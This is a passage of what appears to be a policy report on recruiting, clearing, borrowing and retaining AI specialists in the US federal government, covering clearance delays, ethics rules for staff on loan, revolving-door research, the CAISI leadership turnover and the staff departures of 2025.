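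The reply is reasonable, but it is a better argument for hiring young people early than for an academy. Staff learn how an agency works mainly by working there, and a scholarship for third-year students lets students start sooner. Technical judgment may be harder to acquire. People who can spot a mistake in code written by a model have usually written a lot of code themselves, and employers with good AI tools have less reason to give beginners that practice. This could justify public spending on training, though it is unclear how much practice people will need to review code well.

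Scholarship programmes can also change subjects more easily than a new university could. The secretary of defense can add subjects to the Defense Department's programme without a new law, and can fund specialised certificates as well as degrees. A university would have to replace courses and perhaps professors.

The best remaining argument for a campus is the leadership culture that the commissioner José-Marie Griffiths expected it to create. A shared culture would remain useful even after particular programming languages became outdated. However, she offered no evidence that civilian technologists need to study together to develop such a culture.

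## Getting specialists cleared for secret work

Some specialists can't do the work the government recruits them for until they have a security clearance, an official decision that they are fit to see secret information. The two main levels are Secret and Top Secret.

Most federal AI jobs don't require a security clearance. A data scientist who improves a benefits agency's model doesn't need one, and neither does a programme manager who buys AI for a civilian agency, though both still go through a background check. Someone who may have to advise the president during an AI-enabled attack needs a clearance.

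Whether people who test models need clearances depends on the test. CAISI can measure a public model's hacking skills without classified information. But an executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to evaluate some frontier models through a classified benchmarking process, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The staff who run that process will presumably need clearances.

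A testing office such as CAISI could still assign classified tests to a small cleared team and hire everyone else without waiting for clearances. According to its *Requirements and Policies Manual*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory holds no classified material, and only a limited number of its employees must have clearances.

### From sponsorship to decision

People can't apply for a clearance on their own. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for work that requires it.

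The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire. Officials said in GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that this usually takes three to ten days, and that correcting a faulty form takes another two to five. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that does about 95% of federal background investigations, found errors in 5% of applications, while the US Agency for International Development found them in half.

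Investigators look into the candidate's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any criminal conduct, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. The CIA also gives applicants a polygraph test. A former CIA executive writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that the whole process took about six months when they first joined the agency decades ago.

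An official called an adjudicator then reviews the findings and decides whether to grant the clearance. Most agencies do this for their own employees. If the specialist later changes agencies, the new one is generally supposed to accept the existing clearance without another investigation, a policy known as reciprocity.

### How long it takes

Between January and March 2026, an initial Secret clearance took an average of 85 days and an initial Top Secret clearance took 148, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. The council projected averages of 82 and 146 days for April to June, against targets of 40 and 75.

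Contractors wait longer. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives DCSA's figures for contractors. ClearanceJobs later reported averages that include the slowest cases.

| Who | Period | Cases measured | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole government | January–March 2025 | Fastest 90% | 122 days | 206 days |
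| Whole government | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole government | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Contractors | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Contractors | April–June 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |

ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that the government-wide average wait for a clearance includes a very large number of military recruits. Many recruits are young and have short work histories, so they are presumably quick to investigate. An AI researcher in their thirties who joins a civilian agency will probably wait longer than average.

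DCSA claimed in June 2026 that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That may be true of individual checks, but DCSA's Top Secret-level investigations still averaged 82 days across all cases that quarter. Faster investigations also don't shorten the decision that follows. For contractors seeking Top Secret clearances, the investigation took 97 days and the decision another 126, so even an instant investigation would have left them waiting more than four months.

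The official figures for 2020 to 2024 were too low. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics from fiscal 2024 and found that 36 were wrong, mostly because of one mistake. DCSA was supposed to remove the slowest 10% of cases and average the rest. It also removed the slowest cases in each phase, so the phase averages left out too many delays. At the General Services Administration, for example, the correct average for the first phase was 36 days, but the official one was 28.

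DCSA said it had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so this error shouldn't account for the improvement in 2026. Separately, GAO found that the official times left out up to 15 days that candidates spent completing and correcting their forms.

### What the reform has changed

The government began its current reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018. The biggest change is continuous vetting, in which automated systems keep checking cleared employees' records and alert security staff to possible problems. Under the old system, investigators re-examined these employees at intervals of several years, so an agency could take a long time to learn of an arrest or a serious debt. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

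Continuous vetting also creates work for investigators. From April to June 2026, pending investigations triggered by alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. That document puts DCSA's total backlog at over 152,000 cases, up from 98,000 in January, while the council's main report for that quarter gives 121,000. The backlog is growing again by either count, and new applicants may soon have to wait longer.

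The computer system meant to support the reform is years late. The Defense Department started work on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016, after cyberattacks in 2015 exposed personal data, including vetting files, on over 22 million people. It expected to finish in 2019. Czyz (2026) testified for GAO in *Personnel Vetting* that the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems by the end of fiscal 2024, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

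The department paused the project in 2024 and now aims to modernise the old systems by fiscal 2027 instead of replacing them entirely. GAO considered the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because the project's managers had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project. The managers replied that doing so would misrepresent their more flexible way of working. The completion date for the wider reform has slipped from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028.

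Clearances got faster even though NBIS was unfinished. The average time for a Top Secret clearance fell by 57 days in one quarter, after DCSA had cut its backlog by more than half in a year. NBIS probably matters more for automating simple decisions and giving agencies access to each other's records.

Agencies can also let people start work before the investigation is finished, through a preliminary determination based on fingerprints and a few quick checks. For the most sensitive posts, this took an average of 24 days in April to June 2026. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary determination doesn't by itself let someone see secrets.

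To start secret work before their investigation is finished, specialists need an interim clearance, which gives temporary access. In January 2025, President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for new officials for up to six months. In an essay, a former CIA executive accepts that a new administration needs such a shortcut, but warns of the danger if the investigation never follows. The essay cites a report by the news channel MS NOW that one presidential aide worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the process.

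Reciprocity works well inside the Defense Department, where DCSA now takes about two days to accept an existing clearance. In mid-2019 it took 40 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The government has no reliable data on how well reciprocity works between other agencies. In a survey for GAO's *Federal Workforce*, 28 of 31 agencies said the computer records they needed were sometimes incomplete. Some agencies also distrusted others' vetting or lacked access to the classified database that holds intelligence agencies' clearance records.

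### One candidate's wait

Suppose a researcher accepts a tentative offer to help run the government's classified AI tests, a job that requires a Top Secret clearance. She spends ten days on the clearance questionnaire and makes no mistakes. She starts work two weeks after the agency allows her to, and needs a month to learn the job. If she starts before her clearance arrives, she needs another two weeks after it arrives to learn the classified systems.

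| Milestone | Early 2025 speed, no early start | Early 2026 speed, early start | Reform's target speed, early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits questionnaire | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Receives clearance | Day 216 | Day 158 | Day 85 |
| Starts work | Day 230 | Day 48 | Day 48 |
| Does useful classified work | Day 260 | Day 172 | Day 99 |

Without the reform, a specialist would need about eight and a half months to become useful on classified work. At the clearance speed of early 2026, she needs a little under six months, and if the government meets its targets, she will need just over three.

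The early start makes the biggest difference to the candidate, because she joins six months sooner and has less time to accept another job. It helps the agency only if she has unclassified work to do until her clearance arrives. At the 2026 speed, she would wait 110 days in the office, or 15% of a two-year Tech Force term.

The comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect, because agencies were already using preliminary determinations in 2024. All three timetables also use averages that leave out the slowest cases, and her case could easily be one of those if she has close relatives abroad.

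### What is harder about clearing AI researchers

Many AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. With rare exceptions, only citizens can get a clearance, so a permanent resident must first naturalise. Naturalisation took an average of nearly 13 months in 2026, and citizenship approvals in the first eight months of the year were 72% lower than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026). Citizenship and a clearance together could easily take a year and a half. Researchers who are already citizens may have parents, former colleagues or co-authors abroad, and investigators have to look into those ties.

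AI researchers also have other offers. The council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of vetting, though it has no figures. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A frontier lab could hire any AI specialists among them within weeks.

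Even after the wait for a clearance, the working conditions can make the job less attractive. People usually do classified work in a secured room, without their phones, on computers cut off from the internet. A researcher can't do this work from home and may not have the coding assistants and software libraries they used every day at a lab. If the NSCAI was right that poor tools deter technical people from working in government, classified jobs will be especially hard to fill.

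### Clearing company researchers in advance

In an emergency, the government might need AI company employees who have no clearance. Existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow for this, according to *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) by the legal think tank LawAI. One remedy is to clear some company researchers in advance.

The main reason to clear AI company staff in advance is speed. If hackers used an AI model to attack the power grid, an engineer who helped train the model might quickly see how to stop them, but officials couldn't show the engineer secret evidence without a clearance. An emergency waiver might help, but officials would have to trust someone they had hardly checked. Cleared staff would also be useful before a crisis. RAND includes sharing intelligence with AI developers in one of its models for improving their security, and someone at each company would need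 permission to read it.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 took a step in this direction. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, it told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with "personnel vetting" among the things the agencies could offer. The aim was to protect the most advanced models. A company could want help checking whether an employee might steal a model without wanting that employee cleared to see government secrets.

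The rules for clearing companies don't suit emergencies. A company needs its own clearance before it can handle classified information. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs the information for a specific contract. DCSA also examines the company's owners and any foreign influence over them. No such contract exists for a crisis that hasn't happened, so the government would have to sign standing agreements with the labs or make individual researchers part-time advisers.

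The most obvious objection is that each additional person with access to secrets could leak them. Foreign spies already have good reason to target staff at frontier labs, and access to classified information would make those staff more valuable targets. An employee might also learn something that helps their company, such as which dangerous capabilities the government plans to test for. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce this danger but don't eliminate it, because employees will still remember what they have read.

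Advance clearance could also favour the largest companies, which already have security departments and government contacts. A company clearance shows government customers that officials have vetted the company, which could help it win other work. Smaller labs have made a similar complaint about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Some fear that customers will pass over open models for closed ones that appear to have the government's approval.

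A small reserve of cleared specialists seems worth the risk. The government could clear a few dozen people from large and small companies, universities and non-profit groups, and give them access to particular secrets only when it needed their help. Continuous vetting makes such a reserve easier to maintain than it would have been under the old system. Its members should also take part in regular exercises with the officials they would advise, because officials can't tell from a clearance whose technical judgement to trust.

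## Borrowing specialists from industry

Some specialists would work for the government for a year or two, or for a few weeks a year, but won't give up a career at a company or university to do it. Agencies can borrow them in several ways, which differ mainly in who can take part, who pays and how strictly the ethics laws apply.

Three criminal laws matter most to a borrowed specialist. The conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. The salary law stops an outside employer from paying them for their government work, unless another law allows it. After they leave, the post-employment law restricts how they can represent a new employer before the government.

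| Route | Who can take part | Who pays | Length | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, other governments, research centres and some non-profits | The home employer, the agency or both | Up to two years, extendable to four | Most federal ethics laws |
| Special government employee | Anyone the agency chooses | The agency or nobody; a private employer can keep paying | Up to 130 days in any 365 | Most rules, some in a weaker form |
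| Pentagon talent exchange | Company staff | The company | Three months to two years | Most federal ethics laws, plus limits on seeing other companies' secrets |
| Outside-funded fellowship | Depends on the fellowship | A foundation or scientific society | Usually about a year | Those of the host office |
| Unpaid leave (Tech Force managers) | Staff of partner companies | The agency | As agreed | All the rules for ordinary employees |

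### Universities, part-time advisers and exchanges

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency could borrow a machine-learning professor but not an engineer from Google, because companies can't take part. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the person must have held a career job at their home organisation for at least 90 days, and can work for the agency full-time, part-time or occasionally. The agency signs an agreement with the home organisation and doesn't need OPM's approval.

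The act lets agencies get around federal pay limits. A professor on loan can stay on the university's payroll at the usual salary, and the agency can repay the university for all, some or none of it. But some agencies set their own limits. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) reports that officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, called theirs one of the biggest barriers to using the act.

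Agencies have made little use of this route. GAO studied the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA and the General Services Administration because it expected them to be frequent users. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, the four agencies borrowed about 519 people and lent out 41. Borrowed staff always made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce.

Officials told GAO that borrowing people was quicker and easier than hiring them. One borrowed specialist managed AI research at DARPA and, officials said, helped produce major advances in voice recognition. But officials at all four agencies said the program was not well known. OPM doesn't know how often it is used across the government, and disagreed with GAO's recommendation to collect complete data.

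Agencies mostly found these people through existing professional relationships rather than advertisements. This saves time but favours people whom officials already know. The act is a poor way to find a permanent leader for a technical team. OPM says borrowed staff may lead projects but may not rate or discipline federal employees. However, NASA told GAO that its borrowed supervisors did handle performance reviews.

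Company staff can instead become special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365, or about half of a normal working year. Most ethics rules apply to them, sometimes in a less restrictive form, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006). The salary law exempts them, so a frontier lab could keep paying a researcher who spent 100 days a year advising CAISI. This is probably the most attractive arrangement for an AI researcher, and it also leaves the closest ties to the company.

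In the Pentagon's talent exchange, the company pays the salary of the person it lends. Exchanges can also send officials to companies, and the Pentagon has a separate programme of this kind for cyber and IT staff. Members of both parties have proposed one for NASA.

Fellowships are harder to classify because their funding sources differ. The government pays its Presidential Innovation Fellows, while TechCongress, a non-profit, raises outside money to place technologists in congressional offices. Congress gets this expertise for free, but a funder with strong views on AI may influence which experts it gets.

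### A reserve corps for technologists

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps that would have borrowed people for much less time. Members would have worked at least 38 days a year, the traditional commitment of a military reservist, who trains one weekend a month and two weeks a year. They would have served for five years, according to an article excerpted by WestExec, a Washington consultancy. That adds up to at least 190 days, or about nine months of full-time work.

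An agency would have to vet and equip a reservist much as it would a full-time employee, but would get about 15% of the working time. Someone on the permanent staff would also have to keep the project going between visits.

In 2021 Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create such a corps inside the General Services Administration. They reduced the minimum to 30 days a year. The bill did not become law.

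Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed a narrower civilian cybersecurity reserve the same year, based on an idea from the national service commission. In the defence policy law of December 2022, Congress asked only for an independent assessment of such a reserve for the Pentagon.

The Army did something similar in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in an Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the Army; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, who had previously led research at OpenAI. News reports put their commitment at about 120 hours a year, or 15 eight-hour days, less than half what the commission wanted from its reservists.

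Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, reserve officers on active duty solely for training count as special government employees. Those who volunteer for more than 130 days of extended active duty fall under the ordinary rules. An executive who serves a few weeks a year can therefore keep a company salary more easily than one who joins for two years.

The Army said the four would not share information with their companies or do work that could benefit them financially. Their appointment shows that the military can bring in part-time technologists without a new law. It is weak evidence that a digital reserve would work, because the commission wanted many skilled workers, and four executives who each serve 15 days a year can offer advice but not much engineering.

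### The companies behind the Tech Force

OPM also wants about 100 experienced managers from companies to guide the engineers it is recruiting through the Tech Force, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*. Companies nominate the managers, who take unpaid leave to join the government. By June 2026 the programme had 37 partner companies, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Public Sector, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, but not Anthropic.

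The partners also promised to provide training and speakers, and to help Tech Force staff find private-sector jobs afterwards. But the staff loans have started slowly. According to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*, OPM expected the first manager to arrive in early June, six months after the programme's launch, and had not said which company they came from. The programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, confirmed later in June that the first manager had started work at OPM.

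Hennecken wants officials to spend time at companies too. He said companies involved in NASA Force were keen on exchanges in both directions, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. To his knowledge, NASA staff had previously gone to companies such as Boeing and Blue Origin for only a week or two, which he thought was too short to understand how the companies worked. But officials told GAO that they rarely lent staff because they couldn't do without them for several years, especially when the post would stay vacant.

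The case for short tours is that outsiders bring habits and knowledge that agencies lack. Amy Gleason, acting head of the US DOGE Service (formerly the US Digital Service), said people lose their private-sector perspective after four years in government, according to Federal News Network. Her office normally hires people for two years and can usually renew their terms once. This limit seems sensible for someone who advises on current software practice, but less so for someone who has to understand a complicated benefits system.

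Companies have their own reasons to take part. Bhavin Shah, founder of the AI assistant company Moveworks, called the Tech Force a chance to increase the government's use of AI, and told FedScoop that tools like his company's belong there. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Jacobs notes that many of the partner companies had made large political donations to President Trump, which raised questions about conflicts of interest. Kupor replied that the value of the companies' expertise outweighed the risks.

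### Recusal, shares and the next job

Officials usually deal with a conflict of interest by recusing themselves, meaning they stay out of the matter. This causes the agency little trouble if the conflict rarely comes up, but it is a bigger problem if the agency borrowed someone for what they know about their own industry.

Suppose a manager on leave from a cloud-computing company joins an agency that is about to buy cloud services. She has to stay out of any purchase her company might bid for, even if she owns no shares, because the law covers the interests of an official's employer and of anyone who has promised the official a job. The agency therefore loses her help on the decision she is probably best qualified to advise on.

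The same problem would affect model testing. A researcher on leave from OpenAI couldn't grade OpenAI's models. Grading a rival's model might also be a conflict, because a bad result could delay the rival's release and help OpenAI. If CAISI borrowed one tester from each of four labs, every model would have to go to CAISI's permanent staff or to testers from competing companies. Borrowed researchers would be more useful for designing tests, though their employers could still benefit from tests that suited their models.

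Recusal lasts longer when a borrowed manager keeps a financial stake in her company. According to Jacobs, Kupor said OPM was preparing ethics guidelines that would let borrowed managers keep their stock options. This would help with recruiting, since a manager at a successful AI company may have options worth far more than a federal salary. But the options' value depends on the company's success, so the manager has a reason to favour it for as long as she holds them.

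Selling shares removes that particular conflict, but employees can't sell unvested options, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Federal rules exempt small holdings, normally up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of a company directly involved in a matter. A lab researcher's holdings could easily exceed that limit, and the exemption doesn't cover private companies.

An agency can also waive the conflict-of-interest law. Special government employees have their own waiver provisions, according to the Office of Government Ethics guide *Special Government Employees*. An agency can grant a waiver to an advisory committee member if the need for the member's services outweighs the possible conflict. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, received waivers covering investments in AI and cryptocurrency. Waivers let an agency use people it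 would otherwise have to exclude, but the public then has to trust that their investments didn't affect their advice.

Rules about shares don't cover looser ties to a company. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny used a "little-known law" to hire staff in the Biden White House who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a non-profit group that received money from a major Anthropic investor, and some people called this a conflict of interest. Recusal seems unlikely to solve this problem. A few wealthy donors fund much of the AI policy research done outside companies, so an agency that avoided everyone with such ties would rule out many independent experts.

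Later employment is the hardest conflict to manage, because nobody knows in advance where an official will work next. The post-employment law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government on a specific contract or case they worked on, but it doesn't usually stop them from taking a job with the company involved. A separate law bars some officials who handled contracts above $10 million from accepting pay from the contractor for a year. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had declined temporary assignments because of these limits.

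The partners' promise to help Tech Force staff find jobs makes every partner company a possible future employer. Kupor has said the government should help people who want to leave for the private sector. An official has to stay out of matters affecting a company while negotiating for a job there, but not while merely hoping for an offer.

Specialists can still be suspected of conflicts of interest after they leave government for industry. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had joined OpenAI by July 2026. That month, he said the administration would eventually create regulatory risk for users of Chinese models. Sacks questioned whether Ball was advocating rules that would benefit his new employer, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball replied that he was not recommending that Chinese AI be discouraged without justification.

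### Research on the revolving door

Economists have studied whether moving between government and industry, which critics call the revolving door, affects how officials treat companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared the decisions of US patent examiners who later joined law firms or companies with those of their colleagues. They found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. These examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, as measured by fewer citations in later patents.

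Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They followed 336 lawyers involved in 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, which suggests that they were showing off their skill. But there was some evidence that lawyers in Washington who moved to firms that defended clients against the commission had enforced the rules less aggressively.

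Both results make sense if officials try to impress future employers, because employers value different things. A law firm wants lawyers who win difficult cases, while a company that needs patents may prefer an examiner who has been helpful. Model testers are probably more like the lawyers, since finding a dangerous flaw that others missed is a good way to impress a lab. Officials who choose between vendors seem closer to the examiners, because it is hard to tell whether a generous decision was a mistake.

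Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser studied how share prices moved when presidents named people from industry to senior Defense Department posts. The shares of companies connected to the appointees rose more than expected. Investors evidently thought the appointments would help those companies, but the study doesn't establish whether they expected favours or better-informed purchases by the department.

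Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated connections from expertise more cleanly by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. The lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24% when that senator left office. They still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

These studies give good reasons to worry about impartiality, particularly in purchasing, but they don't show that borrowing specialists is a mistake. Most of the people studied changed jobs permanently, whereas a company manager on leave expects to return to a known employer. That probably strengthens the incentive to help the employer, but it also makes the conflict easier to identify, because the agency knows from the first day which company's business the manager should avoid.

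### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Few candidates could have known more about the models the office tests. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had led research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed Burns four days into the job, reportedly in part because of the administration's "antipathy toward Anthropic". MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, says officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

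The Commerce Department's account was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department picked Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from the first Trump administration. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell's article originally said Burns would leave CAISI, but a later version removed this.

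The accounts differ on whether he had properly started, and the department did not publicly confirm the reason the *Post* reported. That reason is plausible because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

There was also a reasonable argument against appointing Burns, which was that he might have had to leave important work to a deputy. Federal ethics rules normally keep new officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models CAISI most needed to understand. But the reported objection was to Burns's connection with Anthropic, not to recusal or share ownership.

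The administration did not object to everyone from a frontier lab. Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was still CAISI's head of AI safety, and OpenAI was a Tech Force partner. The administration seems to have objected to Burns because he had worked at a company in dispute with the president's officials.

This is a serious problem for recruiting, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a researcher can't know which of them will be out of favour in two years. Someone who leaves a lab for the government gives up a good job and could lose the new one over a dispute they had no part in. A future administration might be just as suspicious of people from xAI or Palantir.

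Fall left after three months, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the *Post*'s account is right, much of the embarrassment was avoidable, because Burns's most recent employer was publicly known and the White House could have objected before the Commerce Department chose him.

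## Keeping the specialists who were hired

Many people who joined during the AI Talent Surge left within months of President Trump's return to office in January 2025. The new administration wanted a smaller workforce, and its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for its first four months, pressed agencies to cut staff.

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), which covers 22 major agencies, gives the best count of how employees left. About 378,000 people left these agencies in 2025 and 127,000 joined, shrinking the combined workforce by 11%.

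| How people left | Number in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignation or retirement | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, and temporary appointments that ran out | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Early retirement because of a reorganisation or layoffs | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Layoff | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Other, including transfers and deaths | 13,487 | 3.6% |

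OPM began deferred resignation with an email to federal workers on 28 January 2025. Anyone who agreed to resign by the end of September could stop working and stay on full pay until then. Eos (2026) puts the number who left this way at about 154,000. GAO's figure may be lower because it covers fewer agencies and only people who had left by early January 2026.

Firings of probationary employees are harder to count than the table suggests. Two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate fired staff, but higher courts then suspended the orders. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang 2026) describes employees who were fired and reinstated several times. Others spent months on leave after their agencies reinstated them. GAO's count may miss people who resigned after an agency fired and reinstated them.

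AI recruits were newer than most federal employees, so dismissal during probation probably accounted for far more than 1.8% of their departures.

### How many surge recruits stayed

Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped the Biden administration hire about 250 AI experts, estimated in April 2025 that about 10% of them were still in government, which would be roughly 25 people. Her estimate, reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025), is the figure most often quoted.

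Quirarte knew the recruits better than almost anyone, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration and was presumably relying on what former colleagues told her. The timing also makes the number less certain, because someone who had accepted deferred resignation would have stopped work by April but could still have been on the payroll. Several other former officials told Bennett that the administration had quickly pushed out most of the recruits, and the White House did not respond. It is fairly safe to say that most had left, but the 10% figure is a guess.

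It may also be too low. If half of the 52 US Digital Corps fellows planned for the surge were in the class that graduated in July 2026, those fellows alone would make up Quirarte's entire count of remaining hires, though she may not have been counting them.

The former officials said that DOGE fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms, and that others lost their jobs when it took over the US Digital Service and when it closed 18F. On 3 April 2025, while these losses continued, the president's budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience of designing and deploying AI.

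The net loss of about 16,700 IT workers by June 2026 is much better evidence, because it comes from OPM's personnel data. But an IT count includes many people who never worked on AI, and it can leave out data scientists, who are among the most important specialists, because they have their own official occupation. Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI specialists who left.

### Announced cuts and actual losses

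The widest gap between what officials planned and what they did was at NIST, the parent agency of CAISI (then called the AI Safety Institute). In February 2025, all of NIST's probationary employees were expecting to lose their jobs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Frazier counts 497 of them, out of a staff of about 3,400. Fortune (2025) warned that the cut might be fatal to the institute because most of its employees were still on probation.

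On 3 March the Commerce Department fired 73 people, but the institute survived. Of the 73, 42 worked in the offices that administer the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Axios (2025) reported that none of those fired were technical staff.

NIST had lost more than 700 people by early 2026 and was 17% smaller. Only about 80 had taken deferred resignation, and OPM's data show no completed layoffs, so most presumably resigned or retired in the ordinary way. The NIST laboratory that sets computer security standards lost about 89 people and had 289 remaining, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

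On the first day of his second term, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the home of DOGE. A month later, 21 of its engineers, data scientists and product managers resigned together, refusing to use their skills to "dismantle critical public services", according to WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE*. That was about a tenth of the office's spring 2024 staff. One of them, a former Amazon and Twitter engineer, wrote that his team had saved taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars a year without firing anyone, according to Fortune (2025). The office still exists, and by June 2026 it was working with a dozen agencies.

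All 14 members of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, including its director, were leaving in April 2025, 11 of them through deferred resignation, according to WLS-AM (2025). The director had expected her team to help DOGE automate Pentagon work and adopt AI. One member said that new restrictions had left them unable to do their jobs, according to SOFX, which adds that the team had already struggled for years to fill its posts and that a 2024 audit had criticised previous directors.

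Its projects went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's main AI office, which was also losing people. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* names several senior officials who had left by May 2025. The Pentagon also abolished the office's technology directorate, according to budget papers reported by DefenseScoop. The office's new head, Douglas Matty, left in December, after about eight months in the job, to work on the Golden Dome missile-defence programme.

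It is unclear how many people the office lost. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) gives "nearly 60 percent of its workers", but this could refer to the whole office or only to the team behind Advana, a data platform with more than 72,000 users. An anonymous official guessed at turnover of "close to what, 60 percent?" The figure shouldn't be used for the whole office without better evidence. The article does explain how a few departures could stall a large project. Commercial software needs months of security checks before the Pentagon can use it, and someone must know where the department keeps its data. Two of Advana's senior architects had left, and in July 2025 the department suspended a planned $15 billion contract to upgrade the platform. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded".

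The AI Corps at DHS has reportedly disbanded, and its remaining members have been reassigned, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. DHS did not answer questions about the team. This is the oddest case, because the department's total workforce shrank by less than 1% in 2025. The corps had 50 posts at its height and drew more than 14,000 applications. The official who led it is now recruiting a team of ten at the Secret Service, which is part of DHS, and calls the corps "a great model".

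### Why quick appointments are easy to end

An agency can hire someone quickly by skipping some of the screening or by promising them less, and both make the job easier to end.

Less screening makes bad hires more likely, so an agency needs a way to remove them. The trial period provides one, and for a Tech Force fellow on a two-year appointment it could last as long as the job. An agency can also let a fellow's appointment expire, which ends the job without a dismissal.

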